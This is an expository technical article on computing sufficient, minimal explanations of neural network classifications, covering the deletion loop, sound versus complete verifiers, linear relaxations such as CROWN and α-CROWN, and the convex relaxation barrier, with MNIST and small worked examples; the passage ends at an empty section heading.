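# Minimal explanations of neural networks under approximate and exact verifiers

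## Sufficient explanations and the verifiers that check them

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features that a computer program has proved sufficient for that decision. As long as those features keep their values, no permitted change to the other features can alter the outcome. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, have computed such explanations for text and especially for images, where the features are pixels.

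*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on networks including a small image classifier. The classifier's input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection. It passes the 784 brightness values through two layers of ten units each and returns ten scores, one per digit. It is right about 93.76% of the time. If it classifies a picture as a 7, which of the 784 pixels are enough to guarantee that answer when every other pixel may become a little lighter or darker?

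A sufficient explanation of a handwritten digit can include more than the pixels of the pen stroke. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) found that a network's explanation for a handwritten 2 also included dark background pixels, since white pixels on the left or in the middle might have made the digit a 0 or a 3. A region that looks important can also be far from sufficient. Wu and colleagues took explanations of 100 MNIST images from Anchors, a popular heuristic tool, and laid each selected region over 1,000 other images from the dataset. Only 37 of the 100 regions preserved the network's answer every time. This test is harsher than the one a formal explanation has to pass, because using another image can change the remaining pixels by much more than the small amount a formal explanation allows.

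### The network, the margin and the permitted changes

The networks considered here are chains of affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant vector. A ReLU layer applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, which replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the ReLU as a unit that turns on or off depending on its input. Verification is difficult mostly because we don't know in advance which units will be on. The last layer is affine, and its outputs f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) are the scores of the k classes. The predicted class p is the one with the highest score.

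Write x for the original image and x′ for a changed version of it. Whether the decision survives the change depends on a single number, the margin:

m(x′) = min { fₚ(x′) − fᵢ(x′) : i ≠ p }

This is the score of the originally predicted class minus that of its strongest rival. The decision holds while the margin is positive.

The permitted changes form a ball of radius ε around x: every feature may move by at most ε in either direction, independently of the others. For MNIST, Boumazouza and colleagues set ε to 0.05, on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 1. An explanation restricts this ball further. The features inside the explanation are fixed and keep their exact values, while the features outside it are free and may move within the radius. A set S of features is a *sufficient explanation* if

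m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all j in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all j outside S.

If the features in S are fixed, the network's decision stays the same however the other features change within ε. Some papers use the names "weak abductive explanation" or "robust explanation" for such a set.

The idea goes back to *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), which borrowed the prime implicant from logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; conference version 2019) extended it to any model that a constraint solver can encode, including ReLU networks. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) added the bound on the perturbations. VeriX (Wu and colleagues, conference version 2023) extended the bounded definition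 to images and continuous changes.

The size of a sufficient explanation means little without ε, the radius within which the free features may vary, and the user chooses ε. Ignatiev and colleagues had required the decision to hold for any values of the free features, but in a large continuous input space hardly any decision does. La Malfa and colleagues worked with film reviews, in which each word is a vector of numbers. Even with a radius of 0.1 around each word, the smallest sufficient explanation for the phrase "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire phrase. A radius can also be too small. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 0 whose classification survives every change of up to 1% of the brightness range, so the empty set is sufficient and the explanation singles out no pixels.

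### Minimal and minimum

The set of all features is always sufficient, since fixing every feature leaves only the original input, but it is useless as an explanation. People want an explanation with no superfluous features, and there are two ways to define this precisely.

A sufficient explanation is *exactly minimal* if removing any single feature from it allows a real counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the network's decision changes. It is *minimum* if no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

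Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the difference between minimal and minimum explanations with a classifier of three features and one input, surrounded by a small cube of permitted changes. If only feature 2 is fixed, features 1 and 3 can vary across a flat slice of the cube, which contains a counterexample. If features 2 and 3 are both fixed, feature 1 can vary only along a line, which contains no counterexample, so {2, 3} is sufficient. It is also exactly minimal, because neither {2} nor {3} is sufficient alone. The set {1} is also sufficient and exactly minimal, and it is the minimum explanation because it has one feature instead of two.

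An exactly minimal explanation is not necessarily short, and a decision may have several that share no feature. The reason to settle for one is that it takes less computation to find than a minimum explanation, which is the shortest possible. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the number of solver calls grows linearly with the number of features for an exactly minimal explanation, but may grow exponentially for a minimum one. Finding a minimum explanation is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP.

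Their method finds a minimum explanation by collecting counterexamples. Each counterexample changes a group of features, and any sufficient explanation must fix at least one of them, or the counterexample would still be permitted. The program picks a smallest set that includes a feature from every group found so far, then uses a solver to check whether the set is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns a new counterexample, which adds another group. The first set that passes is a minimum explanation, because no smaller set includes a feature from every group. La Malfa and colleagues used this method on texts of up to 100 words. It often struggled to converge when the permitted changes were large, until they added a routine that produced counterexamples in batches. Wu and colleagues judged such methods too computationally demanding for images and aimed for exact minimality.

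The word "optimal" has two meanings in this literature. La Malfa and colleagues use it for an explanation with the least total cost, which is a minimum explanation when all features cost the same. The VeriX paper and much of the work that followed use it for an explanation that is only exactly minimal.

### What a verifier can answer

A single free pixel can take infinitely many values, so running the network on sampled inputs may find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. Proving this requires a *verifier*, a program that analyzes all permitted inputs at once.

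One question to a verifier is a *query*: can the decision change when a given set of features is free? De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, write a query as a tuple of the input, the set of free features, the radius and the network. They describe a verifier as a function that maps each query to one of three values:

- 1, *proved*: the margin stays positive on every permitted input;
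- −1, *counterexample*: the verifier has found a permitted input that changes the decision;
- 0, *undecided*: the verifier has established neither.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but the value of a proof depends on the verifier being *sound*, which means that it never certifies a false claim. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves each query or returns a counterexample, and so never returns 0.

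An unsound verifier could accept a set as sufficient when it is not, and the explanation would then be wrong. A sound but incomplete verifier avoids this error, but it fails to prove that some sufficient sets are sufficient.

Albarghouthi divides the field into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. Constraint-based methods, such as the verifier Marabou, encode the network as a system of constraints and solve it. Abstraction-based methods pass a whole set of inputs through a simpler over-approximation of the network, called a relaxation, and can return "undecided" on a query that is true.

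In practice, the distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is less clear. Deciding a query for a ReLU network is NP-complete, and complete verifiers can take exponential time, so their users set time limits. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per query. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban stress that a complete verifier with a time limit is no longer complete, because any query that runs out of time is left undecided.

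### The deletion loop

A short loop computes a sufficient explanation, given a verifier and a traversal order, which is the order in which the loop tries to free the features.

1. Start with every feature fixed, so that the free set F is empty.
2. Take the next feature j in the order and ask the verifier whether the decision holds with all of F and j free together.
3. If the verifier proves it, add j to F. If it returns a counterexample or stays undecided, leave j fixed for good.
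4. When the order runs out, return the features that are still fixed.

The loop makes one query per feature, so 784 queries for the MNIST network. It predates neural network verification; Wu and colleagues took it from a method that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991 for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints in linear programs. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that any sound and complete tool for deciding whether adversarial examples exist (counterexamples in which a small change flips the decision) can serve as the verifier in this loop.

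Wu and colleagues walk through a run on an input with nine features, taken in order from 1 to 9. The verifier proves the queries for features 1, 2 and 3, so the loop frees all three. For features 4 and 5 it finds counterexamples, concrete inputs that would have changed the decision, so both stay fixed. The loop then frees 6 and 7, keeps 8 fixed and frees 9. The resulting explanation is {4, 5, 8}, and the method also returns a counterexample for each of these features without extra computation.

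The query for feature 6 frees features 1, 2, 3 and 6 together, because testing feature 6 alone would not be enough. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that features which are harmless one at a time can be decisive jointly, as their three-feature example shows. Freeing feature 1 alone is safe because {2, 3} is sufficient. Freeing feature 3 alone is also safe because {1, 2} contains {1}, which is sufficient. Freeing both leaves only feature 2 fixed, which is not sufficient.

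In the same example, the result depends on the traversal order. If the loop visits feature 1 first, it frees that feature, must then keep the other two, and returns {2, 3}. If it visits feature 2 or 3 first, it returns {1}. Much work has gone into finding better orders and making fewer queries, but neither changes the logic of the loop.

### Why one pass is enough

The loop never goes back to a feature it has fixed, even though the free set keeps changing after that feature's turn. It doesn't need to, because every superset of a sufficient explanation is also sufficient.

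To see this, let S be sufficient and let T contain S. Any input permitted under T is also permitted under S, because the extra features that T fixes do not move and so stay within ε. Since S is sufficient, none of these inputs is a counterexample, so T is sufficient too. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call notions of explanation with this property "monotone-inducing". Equivalently, a counterexample remains a counterexample when more features become free.

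First, the loop returns a sufficient explanation. At the start F is empty, so the only permitted input is x itself and the decision holds trivially. The loop then enlarges F only when the verifier has proved that the decision holds with the larger set free, and a sound verifier proves only what is true. So the decision holds with F free at every stage, including the last, and this half of the argument assumes only that the verifier is sound.

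If the verifier is complete, the returned explanation is exactly minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it. For any feature j in the explanation, the verifier did not prove the query with j and an earlier free set F′ free. Because the verifier is complete, there must be a counterexample that changes only j and features in F′. The final free set F contains F′, so the same counterexample is still permitted when F and j are free. The explanation would therefore no longer be sufficient without j.

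It follows that removing any group of features also makes the explanation insufficient. If a smaller subset of the explanation were sufficient, adding back all but one of the missing features would keep it sufficient, by the superset property. But that would give the explanation with a single feature removed, which has a counterexample and so is not sufficient.

This proof uses completeness only once, to infer that a counterexample exists when the verifier does not prove a query. With an incomplete verifier, the loop still runs and its output is still sufficient, but the explanation may include a feature only because the verifier could not decide a query.

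Suppose the loop in the three-feature example tries to free the features in the order 3, 2, 1. The verifier proves that feature 3 can be freed. It can't determine whether 2 and 3 can be freed together, so the loop keeps feature 2, even though the decision does hold with both free. Freeing 1 and 3 together produces a genuine counterexample, so the loop also keeps feature 1. It returns {1, 2}, which is sufficient but not exactly minimal, because {1} is also sufficient. An explanation's *minimality gap* is the number of features that an exact verifier could still remove from it. Here the gap is one, but it can't be detected from the set {1, 2} alone.

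## How linear relaxations certify features and why they miss some

The incomplete verifiers commonly used for ReLU networks compute a lower bound on the margin over all permitted inputs, rather than searching for counterexamples. If the bound is positive, they certify the query. Otherwise they leave it undecided, since the margin can be higher than the bound and may still be positive on every permitted input.

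A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let its margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 0.4 + 0.5·x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂),

with both inputs originally at 0 and a radius of ε = 1, so that a free feature ranges over [−1, 1]. (Besides feeding the two ReLUs, the inputs also reach the output directly. In a strict chain of layers, units that always stay on can carry them there, since ReLU(x₂ + c) − c equals x₂ as long as x₂ ≥ −c.)

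The three x₂ terms cancel. If x₂ is positive, the first ReLU outputs x₂ and the second outputs 0, which leaves x₂ − x₂ + 0 = 0. If x₂ is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x₂, and the sum is again 0. The margin is therefore 0.4 + 0.5·x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant, and freeing it alone leaves the margin at exactly 0.4. Freeing x₁ can flip the decision, because the margin falls to −0.1 at x₁ = −1. The exactly minimal explanation is {x₁}, and the deletion loop finds it whichever feature it tests first, if its verifier is complete.

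### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in the network. This method, interval bound propagation, starts at the inputs. A free feature gets the interval [xⱼ − ε, xⱼ + ε], and a fixed feature gets the single value xⱼ. If the entries of a vector v lie between l and u, the output of an affine layer Wv + b lies in the range

W(l + u)/2 + b ± |W|(u − l)/2,

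where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The program repeats these two steps through all the layers and reads off the lower limit of the margin.

With only x₂ free in the example, x₂ lies in [−1, 1] and both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1]. These intervals allow a value as low as 0.4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.6, so the verifier can't certify x₂ as free, even though the true value is 0.4.

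No single input produces −1.6, because the direct term contributes −1 only if x₂ = −1, while the first ReLU outputs 1 only if x₂ = 1. Interval bounds don't account for two terms depending on the same variable. This happens even without a ReLU. For example, they bound x₂ − x₂ by [−2, 2], although it is always 0. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) describes interval bounds as potentially very loose. Interval bounds are mainly used in training, where they help produce networks that are easy to certify.

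### Linear bounds carried back to the inputs

A better relaxation encloses the output between two linear functions of the input, so that terms such as x₂ − x₂ cancel before the verifier takes a minimum. Xu, Shi and colleagues, in the same paper, gave this family of methods its usual name, linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. Its best-known member is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). The verifier DeepPoly appeared separately, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes it as mathematically identical to CROWN.

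Affine layers need no approximation, so the work is all in the ReLUs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. Both cases are exactly linear. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, has a kink inside the interval, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

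The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u), and no lower straight line is valid. No single line below the graph is best, because a straight line can't follow the kink. A slope of α = 0 is tight for negative inputs, α = 1 is tight for positive ones, and values in between touch the graph only at zero. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

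The program then works backwards from the output. For each rival class:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its two lines. Use the lower line if its weight is positive and the upper line if its weight is negative, so that the sum can only decrease.
3. Each line contains the input of a unit, which is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that function and collect the terms.
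4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function that lies below the margin for all permitted inputs:

m(x′) ≥ a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼx′ⱼ.

Its minimum needs no solver. Each free feature moves by ε in its most harmful direction, and each fixed feature stays where it is. If F is the set of free features, the minimum is

a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ − ε Σ |aⱼ|, where the last sum runs over the features in F.

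The query succeeds if this bound is positive for every rival. Each free feature lowers the bound by ε|aⱼ|, while fixed features do not lower it, so Boumazouza and colleagues can certify batches of features at once.

In the example, both ReLUs have inputs in [−1, 1] when x₂ is free. The first has a weight of −1, so it needs its upper line, 0.5·x₂ + 0.5. The second has a weight of +1, so it needs its lower line. Its input is −x₂, so this line is −αx₂, and

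m ≥ 0.4 + x₂ − (0.5·x₂ + 0.5) − αx₂ = −0.1 + (0.5 − α)x₂.

The interval is symmetric, so CROWN's rule gives α = 1. The bound becomes −0.1 − 0.5·x₂, which has a minimum of −0.6 at x₂ = 1. A slope of 0 would give the same minimum at x₂ = −1. This is 1 higher than the minimum from interval bounds, but the verifier still can't certify x₂ as free.

In deeper networks, the program needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. It gets them by running the same backward procedure with each unit's input in place of the margin, one layer after another. For m layers of n units each, Zhang and colleagues calculate that this takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total. They report computing bounds for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Because CROWN can choose the slope of the lower line freely, it certified radii up to 26% larger than its predecessor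 Fast-Lin, which always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

### Choosing the slopes

CROWN sets each slope from one ReLU's interval, without regard to how the rest of the network uses that unit. This works poorly in the two-input example, where a slope of α gives a bound of −0.1 − |0.5 − α| at ε = 1. The bound improves from −0.6 to −0.1 as α moves from 1 to 0.5, where the x₂ terms cancel and leave only the constant. Fast-Lin, the older method, happens to use a slope of 0.5 here, so it does better than CROWN on this network.

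*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables, a method now known as α-CROWN. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the program can search for those that give the highest lower bound. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes a step along the gradient, returns any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint, and repeats. The search may not find the best slopes, but every bound it computes is sound.

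The main alternative is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It keeps both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line. These three lines form a triangle around the kink, so this is called the triangle relaxation. With the units' intervals held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as this linear program. Xu and colleagues found that their method, α-CROWN, can give a tighter bound because it also improves the intervals inside the network, which depend on slopes in earlier layers and which the linear program keeps fixed. Their bounding step ran one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

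In the example there are no earlier layers to improve, so the triangle relaxation also gives −0.1. It reaches this value at x₂ = 0, with the first ReLU outputting 0.5 and the second outputting 0. The real first ReLU outputs 0 there, but the relaxation allows 0.5 because the point (0, 0.5) lies on the top edge of that ReLU's triangle.

The same calculation for a general radius ε shows when each method starts to fail. With x₂ free, intervals give 0.4 − 2ε, CROWN gives 0.4 − ε, and the best slopes give 0.4 − 0.5ε.

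| Verifier | Lower bound at ε = 1, only x₂ free | Fails on x₂ alone from | Fails on x₁ and x₂ together from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.6 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.16 |
| CROWN | −0.6 | ε = 0.4 | ε ≈ 0.27 |
| α-CROWN, best slopes | −0.1 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 0.4 |
| Exact | 0.4 | never | ε = 0.8 |

At ε = 1, the deletion loop therefore returns {x₁, x₂} instead of {x₁} with any of the three relaxations. With the best slopes, the bound is −0.1 whether only x₁ or only x₂ is free, so the bound alone can't distinguish the two cases. A counterexample exists when x₁ is free, because −0.1 is the true minimum there, but the −0.1 for x₂ is an artefact of the relaxation.

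At ε = 0.5, both features can vary together without changing the decision, so the exactly minimal explanation is the empty set. But if the loop uses α-CROWN and tries x₁ first, it frees x₁ with a bound of 0.15, gets a bound of −0.1 when it tries to free x₂ as well, and returns {x₂}. With CROWN, it returns {x₂} in either order. This explanation is sufficient, as every set is here, but x₂ has no influence on the network's output.

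### Where the looseness comes from

Each of the two triangles in the example is the tightest convex shape around its own ReLU, but the verifier draws them separately. The real outputs always satisfy ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = x₂. The two triangles don't enforce this equation, so the first unit's output can be at the top of its triangle while the second's is at the bottom. Linear bounds do better than intervals because they keep track of how each line depends on the inputs, but they don't capture how the errors of different units are related.

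The size of the error depends on the interval. The upper line of an unstable ReLU is furthest from the real function at z = 0, where the distance is

u|l|/(u + |l|).

For a symmetric interval [−w, w] this error is w/2, so doubling the interval doubles the error. A larger radius widens the intervals and pushes more of them across zero, so units whose relaxation was exact become unstable. Very small radii can leave every ReLU stable. The network is then affine on the permitted region, and CROWN's bound on the margin over each rival is exact.

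The deletion loop keeps freeing features, which has much the same effect as increasing the radius, since each free feature can widen the interval of every unit that depends on it. Suppose we replaced the two-input network's features with 784 like x₂, each with its own pair of ReLUs and no influence on the output. The true margin would always be 0.4. At ε = 0.05, the radius that Boumazouza and colleagues use for MNIST, each free feature would take 0.1 off the interval bound, 0.05 off CROWN's bound and 0.025 off the best α-CROWN bound. The loop would free 3 features with intervals, 7 with CROWN and 15 with α-CROWN before the bound reached zero. With an exact verifier, it would free all 784. Each error is small, but the relaxation fails because it adds up the worst cases of many units. Real networks don't consist of such pairs, but they do contain many units that respond to the same pixels.

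Depth adds another kind of error, because the verifier computes the intervals in later layers from relaxed bounds on earlier ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list this among the main sources of looseness and warn that it could be especially problematic for very deep or recurrent networks. In the example, the x₂ terms always sum to 0, but at ε = 1 even the best slopes only place the sum in [−0.5, 0.5]. If another ReLU took this sum as its input, the verifier would treat that ReLU as unstable and apply the triangle relaxation, although its real input never changes.

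Boumazouza and colleagues point out an extreme case in which the relaxed margin is not positive even at the original input, so the bound certifies no feature as free.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes improved the example's bound from −0.6 to −0.1, but no choice of slopes can improve it further. The point that gives −0.1 lies inside both triangles, and each triangle is already the smallest convex shape around its ReLU. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to a large class of verifiers and called it the convex relaxation barrier.

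Researchers had built such verifiers in two ways. Some replaced each ReLU with linear constraints. Others worked with the dual problem, in which the program penalizes violations of each constraint and searches for the penalties that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues showed that the dual of the original problem gives exactly the same bound as the best relaxation of each ReLU on its own, even though the original problem keeps its ReLUs intact.

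To measure how much this matters in practice, they computed the best bound that the framework allows. They solved linear programs for the interval of every unit and then for the margins, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes. They compared the results with those of a cheap relaxation and an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each percentage is a share of test images that the network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within the radius. The relaxations give upper limits on this share, since all images they can't certify count toward it. The exact solver gives a range where it ran out of time on some images.

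| Training | Radius | Exact solver | Best single-unit relaxation | Cheap relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
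| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network at a radius of 0.02, the best relaxation failed to certify at least 12.9% of images that the exact solver had proved safe. Its extra computation recovered some of what the faster relaxation missed, but a large gap remained. The last row is the exception, where training had optimized the network for relaxed bounds. How much a relaxation misses therefore depends heavily on both the network and the verifier.

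Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius that each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On ten MNIST images, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Part of that gap may come from attacks that missed the nearest counterexample. All these experiments left every pixel free, as in the deletion loop's query with the largest possible free set. They measure missed proofs, which don't translate directly into a number of superfluous features.

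The contribution of x₂ in the example is the constant 0, so a network without its two ReLUs would compute the same function and get exact bounds. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation can bound exactly on every box of inputs. Among functions of one variable, intervals have such a network for every monotone piecewise linear function but not for the absolute value |x|. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation also have one for every convex piecewise linear function.

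Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing the two-variable function max(x, y) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. The function itself is easy to bound on a box, since its largest and smallest values are at opposite corners. For some functions, then, rewriting or retraining the network can make single-unit relaxations tighter, but it can't make them exact on every box.

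### Relaxing several units together

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately over an interval, and other methods can avoid it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but it also takes into account the affine function that feeds the ReLU and the bounds on each of that function's inputs. The resulting shape can be much tighter than the triangle. It would not help with x₂, however, because each ReLU in the example depends on a single input, and the two shapes are the same for such a unit.

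Relaxing the two ReLUs jointly does help. Every possible combination of x₂, ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) satisfies ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = x₂. Since this equation is linear, it also holds throughout the smallest convex set that contains these combinations. A verifier that computes this set gets a lower bound of exactly 0.4 and certifies x₂ as free at any radius.

A joint relaxation can also give the exact upper bound of the maximum function. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, write this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU by 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so the total can reach 1.5 when both inputs are 1. A joint relaxation of the ReLU's output and all the layer's inputs also bounds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) by 1 − x₂, which limits the total to its true maximum of 1.

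Mao and colleagues proved that relaxations are incomplete even if the verifier treats all the units in a layer together and computes the tightest possible convex set for every layer. In their example, the first layers map a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that form a triangle near the origin with a spike along each axis, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on every reachable pair. But any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0, and a verifier that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude that point later. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

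Processing several layers together does not remove the obstacle either. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network, Mao and colleagues construct a deeper network in which layers that do nothing separate the two important parts, so the relaxation never covers both at once. They call the result a universal convex barrier and checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. For each such relaxation, there are networks on which its bounds are wrong by any chosen amount, but the result does not imply that the relaxation fails on every network or query.

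They also prove that two changes restore exact bounds. The first is to add layers that clip the network's output to its true range without changing its function. This shows that a suitable network exists, but it is not a usable verification method because building the layers requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. The second, which is practical, is to divide the permitted region into pieces on which the relaxation is exact and combine the results. Complete verifiers can use relaxations this way and still get exact results. Joint relaxations never need more pieces than single-unit ones in the worst case, and on some networks they need exponentially fewer.

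## What minimality relative to a verifier guarantees

With an incomplete verifier, the deletion loop no longer guarantees an exactly minimal explanation. It guarantees only a weaker kind of minimality, which depends on the verifier as well as the network.

Let v be a sound verifier. It *certifies* a free set F if it proves that the decision holds with all the features in F free together. Let S be an explanation and F the set of all features outside it. S is *minimal relative to v* if

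- v certifies F, and
- for each feature j in S, v does not certify F ∪ {j}.

Here v means a particular program and its settings, including its rule for choosing slopes and its time limit. A program may prove a query in 300 seconds that it leaves undecided after 60, so changing the time limit can change which explanations are minimal relative to the program.

When v is a relaxation, Boumazouza and colleagues call an explanation that is minimal relative to v abstract minimal, and describe this guarantee as "strictly weaker" than exact minimality. If v certifies an explanation's free set F and the explanation is exactly minimal, then freeing any further feature j allows a counterexample. A sound verifier can't certify a free set that allows a counterexample, so the explanation is also minimal relative to v. The converse fails because v may be unable to certify F ∪ {j} even when the decision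 holds. For a complete verifier, the two properties are the same.

The comparison assumes that v can certify F. In the two-input example at ε = 1, {x₁} is exactly minimal, but it is not minimal relative to intervals, CROWN or α-CROWN, because none of them can prove that x₂ is free to vary.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use a similar notion, with a smaller, abstract network in place of the verifier. An explanation that is minimal for the abstract network is sufficient for the original one but may include unnecessary features. Refining the abstract network step by step gives smaller explanations, until one is minimal for the original network.

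### What still holds

An explanation that is minimal relative to v is sufficient, because v is sound and certifies F.

The explanation S also contains at least one exactly minimal explanation. Let M be a sufficient subset of S with the fewest features, which exists because S is finite and is itself sufficient. Removing any feature from M leaves a smaller subset of S, which can't be sufficient by the choice of M, so M is exactly minimal. Running the deletion loop with an exact verifier, starting from S instead of the full set of features, can find an exactly minimal explanation inside S.

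The minimum explanation therefore has at most as many features as S, and S includes every feature that can change the decision on its own while all the others keep their values. If such a feature were free, F would allow a counterexample, and v could not have certified F. An incomplete verifier may therefore keep features that it could have freed, but it never frees any that it should have kept.

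S may contain several exactly minimal explanations of different sizes. In the three-feature example, {1} and {2, 3} are both exactly minimal. If a very weak verifier keeps all three features, an exact run starting from {1, 2, 3} removes two features when it ends at {1} but only one when it ends at {2, 3}. The minimality gap measured this way therefore depends on the traversal order of the exact run.

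### Features kept because a proof failed

We can infer little about an explanation's size from its minimality relative to v unless we know how good v is. A verifier that certifies only the empty free set is sound, but relative to it the minimal explanation of every MNIST image is all 784 pixels. The same happens with a real relaxation so loose that its margin is not positive even at the original input.

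Every feature in an exactly minimal explanation matters in a precise sense, since changing it together with the free features can flip the decision. People tend to read any minimal explanation this way, but one that is minimal relative to v may include features that don't matter. At ε = 0.5 in the two-input example, the loop with CROWN keeps x₂, which has no influence on the output. In an image, an explanation looks the same whether it includes a dark background pixel because white there could turn a 2 into a 0, or because many unstable ReLUs respond to that pixel and the bounds were too loose to free it.

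Wu and colleagues ran their loop with DeepPoly as well as with the exact verifier Marabou. They described the DeepPoly explanations as still sound but "no longer locally minimal". More precisely, the explanations are no longer guaranteed to be minimal. An explanation can still be exactly minimal if DeepPoly failed only on queries that have counterexamples.

### Counterexamples as witnesses of minimality

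Proving that an explanation S is exactly minimal does not require a complete verifier. The proof must show that S is sufficient, which any sound verifier can do if it certifies F. It must also show that, for each feature in S, removing that feature alone allows a counterexample. Any method can be used to find these counterexamples.

A *witness* for a feature j in S is an input x′ that

- agrees with x on every feature in S except j,
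- differs from x by at most ε in j and in each free feature, and
- receives a different decision from the network.

Checking a witness requires comparing it with x and running the network once. An explanation with 200 features therefore needs one certificate and 200 runs of the network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban likewise point out that establishing this kind of minimality requires a counterexample for each feature in the explanation.

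Each feature j in S needs its own witness, an input that flips the decision while changing j and leaving the rest of S unchanged. The witness has to change j because otherwise it would be a counterexample with only F free, which the certificate rules out. An input that changes ten features of S and flips the decision shows only that those ten can't all be free together, and nine of them might still be superfluous.

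The deletion loop collects witnesses as it runs, because each counterexample it receives for a feature j changes only j and features that stay free to the end. Wu and colleagues used such counterexamples to colour the pixels in the explanation of a handwritten 1. Each pixel's colour shows the class the network assigned to its counterexample, so one group of pixels rules out an 8, another a 5 and another a 2.

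Adversarial attacks can also supply witnesses. An attack typically follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, which takes much less computation than a proof. Boumazouza and colleagues attack each remaining feature separately, while also letting the features freed so far vary, and then fix all the features for which the attack succeeds. They can fix them all at once because freeing more features later can't remove a counterexample.

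Even an incomplete set of witnesses limits how many features an exact verifier can remove from S. If j has a witness, then every sufficient subset of S includes j, because a subset without j would leave j and all of F free, which allows the witness as a counterexample. If 150 of the 200 features in an explanation have witnesses, an exact verifier can remove at most the other 50. In the three-feature example, the run in the order 3, 2, 1 returned {1, 2} with a counterexample for feature 1, so only feature 2 might be removable.

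A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists, since it may have missed one. Counterexamples also become hard to find in large networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban computed sufficient explanations for networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. Their verifier found no counterexamples in several hours of computation per image, so every feature in those explanations was kept because a query timed out.

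### A weaker verifier can return a smaller explanation

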